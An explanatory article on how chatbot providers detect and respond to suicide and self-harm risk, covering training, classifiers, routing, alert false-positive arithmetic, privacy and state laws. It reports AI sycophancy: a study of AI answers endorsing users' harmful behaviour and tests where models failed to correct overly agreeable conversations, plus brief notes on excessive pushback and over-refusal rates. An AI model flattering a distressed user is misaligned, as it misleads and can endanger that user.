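| Control on a feed | Does it work on a chatbot? | Why? |
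|---|---|---|
| Removal after a report | No, as prevention | The only reader has already seen the reply |
| Matching known items | For uploads and links, but rarely for replies | The model seldom repeats its exact wording |
| Lowering an item's rank | In a changed form | Training can make a kind of reply less likely, but the user still needs some reply |
| "Not interested" button | In a changed form, and it can backfire | Ratings can teach a model to please |
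| Limits on viral spread | Not in private chats | A reply doesn't spread |
| Signposts to help | Yes | The chatbot can offer help as soon as someone mentions self-harm |

Platforms block known harmful images and videos by converting each one into a short code, called a hash, and rejecting uploads with the same or a very similar code. A chatbot can phrase the same encouragement to self-harm in thousands of ways, so a list of banned replies would catch almost none of them. Matching would still work for pictures that users upload to a chatbot, or for websites that a search chatbot should never recommend.

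A provider can also copy ranking more directly, by generating several replies and sending the one that a safety classifier scores best. The candidates all respond to the same conversation, so whatever causes one to go wrong will often affect the others. If one reply in a thousand were harmful, two candidates would therefore both be harmful more often than the one time in a million expected if failures were independent.

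The "not interested" button is the riskiest control to copy. Its chatbot equivalent is a thumbs-down, which a despairing user may give to a reply that disagrees with them. Training on those ratings would strengthen the chatbot's tendency to agree. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. Users still came to trust the more flattering systems and wanted to keep using them. The study wasn't about self-harm, but it suggests that user satisfaction is a poor guide to safety.

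Feedback is more useful for testing. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, checks whether newer models better handle real conversations that users have shared through its feedback button. A report about one reply can therefore protect later users, though it comes too late for the person who sent it.

### Training and instructions

Training is the most basic control because it affects every reply. OpenAI writes detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. Clinicians review the guides, write ideal answers and rate the model's replies. The company then trains the model towards the preferred behaviour and measures the results before and after release.

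The operator's instructions are another control, and a company can change them much faster than it can retrain a model. Anthropic publishes the instructions for its own Claude app, which include guidance on sensitive conversations.

In late 2025, Anthropic tested its models without these instructions. The table shows the share of appropriate responses on suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Opus 4.1 (older) | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
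|---|---|---|---|
| A single message showing clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| A longer conversation | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Recovering a conversation that had gone wrong | 36% | 73% | 91% |

In the last test, the model took over partway through a real conversation and treated an older model's replies as its own. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, which makes it harder for them to change course.

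The three models look about equally safe in the top row, but Opus 4.5 failed ten times as often in longer conversations as it did on single messages. Length may not explain the whole increase, because the longer test also penalised replies that were overbearing or refused too much. The models refused fewer than one in a thousand harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research, so their safety didn't depend on avoiding the whole subject.

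These are a company's own tests of models that are now a year old. Common Sense Media (2026) published an independent assessment in March that used accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds, although Claude is officially for adults. Claude offered crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, and held firm when they pushed back or tried to change the subject. But Common Sense Media found that Claude often misjudged whether to give information, listen or refer the user to someone else, and recommended that teenagers not use it for emotional support.

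### Checking the conversation as it happens

A classifier provides a backup if training fails. On Anthropic's app, a small model scans each conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If it detects any, it triggers a banner with local sources of help, including Samaritans in the UK, even if the chatbot doesn't detect the problem. According to Anthropic's published protocol, the banner also appears for fiction about suicide and for people who want to help someone else, so the number of banners is not a count of users at risk.

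Anthropic tells users that studies have found crisis counselling reduces distress. Those studies looked at people who contacted a service, and they don't show how many people contact one because of a banner.

The provider can also route a conversation to a different model, as OpenAI does when it moves sensitive conversations from some of its models to safer ones. This lets the company offer a fast or playful model for everyday use without relying on it in a crisis. But routing doesn't work if the classifier fails to detect the crisis, and a sudden change of tone could feel like rejection to someone who has just disclosed something painful.

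Some warning signs appear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A separate model writes them, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says they are not meant for personalisation.

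OpenAI reported that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests across several conversations. It did not give the starting rates. If 50% is a relative gain, safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so a relevant summary can still contain errors, and an error about someone's mental health could distort later replies.

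Ending a conversation is the most drastic of these controls. Anthropic lets some Claude models do this in rare cases, but according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude’s Well-Being*, the company developed the ability mainly in case the models have welfare worth protecting. For a user in crisis, it could cut off the only conversation in which they have asked for help. OpenAI takes a milder step and reminds users to take a break during long sessions.

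### Why most alerts can be wrong

A provider can also alert a parent, a human reviewer or the emergency services, but it first needs to know how many of its alerts would be correct.

Suppose a chatbot has a million weekly users and 0.15% of them are at risk, the share that OpenAI estimated showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. That is 1,500 people. Suppose also that a classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so only 12% of its alerts are correct:

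share correct = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alarms) = 1,350 ÷ 11,335

| False-positive rate | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |
| 0.01% | 1,350 | about 100 | 93% |

The classifier in the top row correctly classifies 99% of the people who are not at risk, but nearly nine in ten of its alerts are false because those people far outnumber the people who are at risk.

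Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alert does. A mistaken banner wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but a mistaken message to a parent could expose something a teenager wasn't ready to discuss, and an unexpected police visit could frighten someone who was only writing a story. The same classifier might be reliable enough to trigger banners but far too unreliable for alerting parents or police.

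Human reviewers could filter out many of the false alerts. If they confirmed 90% of the correct alerts and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 71% of the remaining alerts would be correct. But the system would then miss 285 of the 1,500 people at risk, and strangers would have read more than 11,000 people's conversations. At ChatGPT's October 2025 scale of 800 million weekly users, reviewers would have to read about nine million conversations a week. At five minutes each, that would take about 19,000 people working full time.

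### Who should find out?

THE Journal (2025) reported in September that OpenAI referred users to suicide helplines, including Samaritans, and listed human review for cases of potential harm to *others*. OpenAI has since added parent alerts, which worked poorly in the independent test described earlier. When a user or third party reports a concern, Anthropic's protocol also has staff judge how specific and imminent the risk is. This involves people without having them watch every conversation.

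*New York prosecutors press AI companies to block help with gun violence* (2026) reports that district attorneys have asked AI companies to go further by having people review high-risk conversations and making emergency referrals when warranted. Their request concerned violence, but a company could use the same system for self-harm.

Every alert or review also creates a record that someone else might obtain. Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, was in bankruptcy proceedings by October 2026, and 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL SEEKS CONSUMER PROTECTIONS IN CHARACTER.AI BANKRUPTCY* (2026) says that the company holds private conversations about mental health and that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on children's use. *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI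 bankruptcy* (2026) adds that a buyer could acquire voice recordings.

Deleting conversations quickly would reduce this danger but create others. A July 2026 draft of a California bill would have required children's chats to be deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot retain them. Deletion would protect a child from a future buyer, but a coroner investigating the child's death might find no chats left to preserve.

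Not all privacy groups oppose safety monitoring. Oakland Privacy, a California campaign group, offered to support that bill if legislators strengthened it. The disagreement is often more about what data a company may keep and who can see it than about whether a chatbot should respond to signs of danger.

### Should the chatbot keep talking?

A chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm may leave someone who has told nobody else without support, but one that talks with them every night may become a substitute for people who could help. Samaritans notes that people often turn to chatbots because of long delays in getting NHS care. Advice to see a professional may therefore not be much help to someone on a waiting list. Samaritans also has serious concerns about whether chatbots are safe or effective, including the risk that they provide harmful information or encouragement.

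The providers have largely rejected outright refusal. Anthropic's protocol is for Claude to remain supportive while encouraging contact with other people, because feeling heard and less isolated can help stabilise someone in crisis. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and respond carefully to the rest. The clinical criteria in the VERA-MH tests, described earlier, favour much the same approach.

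This approach seems right for an immediate crisis, but it is less clear what a chatbot should do about a user who comes back every evening for months. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to tell users who prefer it to people that it should add to their relationships, not replace them. But tuning a chatbot to be pleasant may make it worse at telling lonely users what they need to hear. When Anthropic had models continue older conversations that might have become too agreeable, Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately only 10% of the time. The smaller Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had trained to push back more, did so 37% of the time, though Anthropic's testers sometimes found its pushback excessive. Some of the conversations may not have needed correcting, so the other 90% of Opus's responses were not necessarily failures.

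### What do California and New York require?

California and New York both legally require crisis referral for companion chatbots. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and the State of New York's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
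| Self-harm duty | Maintain and publish a protocol to prevent self-harm content; refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address such expressions; refer users to crisis services |
| Reminders that the chatbot isn't human | Every three hours for known minors | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours, for everyone |
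| Public reporting | Annual reports from 1 July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

The referral duty in both laws protects adults in distress as well as children, but the laws define the covered systems differently. California covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which probably includes some general-purpose assistants. New York covers only systems that remember users, ask unprompted emotional questions *and* sustain personal conversations, and it excludes those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. An assistant that waits for the user to raise personal matters might therefore fall outside New York's law, even though many people confide in such assistants.

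California's reporting rules could produce misleading figures. Operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued, but more referrals could mean more distressed users, better detection or more false alarms. They must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, although the Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on suitable methods. They must also describe protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, that wording could encourage operators to shut down the supportive conversations that clinicians want.

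New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said she wouldn't hesitate to hold companies accountable for unsafe AI products (WSHU, 2025). But there seems to have been no public enforcement action under either law by early December 2026. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October relied on their own consumer protection laws (Phillips, 2026). Neither California nor New York was among them.

California has already gone further for children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. It requires operators either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Its other requirements include risk assessments before release, independent audits and crisis support within the app, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Operators can also be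 liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against harmful outputs, which include excessive flattery and messages that isolate children from friends and family.

The "reasonable measures" standard is more realistic than the one in a bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. That bill would have kept children from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm. Hardly any language model could pass that test, because even a very safe one has some chance of producing a bad reply. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* that OpenAI supported Adam's Law. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed an earlier version as too prescriptive.

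Legislators also narrowed the rule on alerting parents. The July draft would have required an alert within 12 hours if a linked account showed a substantial risk of any of several harms, including severe emotional harm. The bill they passed requires notice when there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm, or when the operator knows a child has self-harmed. The narrower rule should produce fewer false alarms, but it could miss a child whose messages become gradually more hopeless without mentioning a plan.
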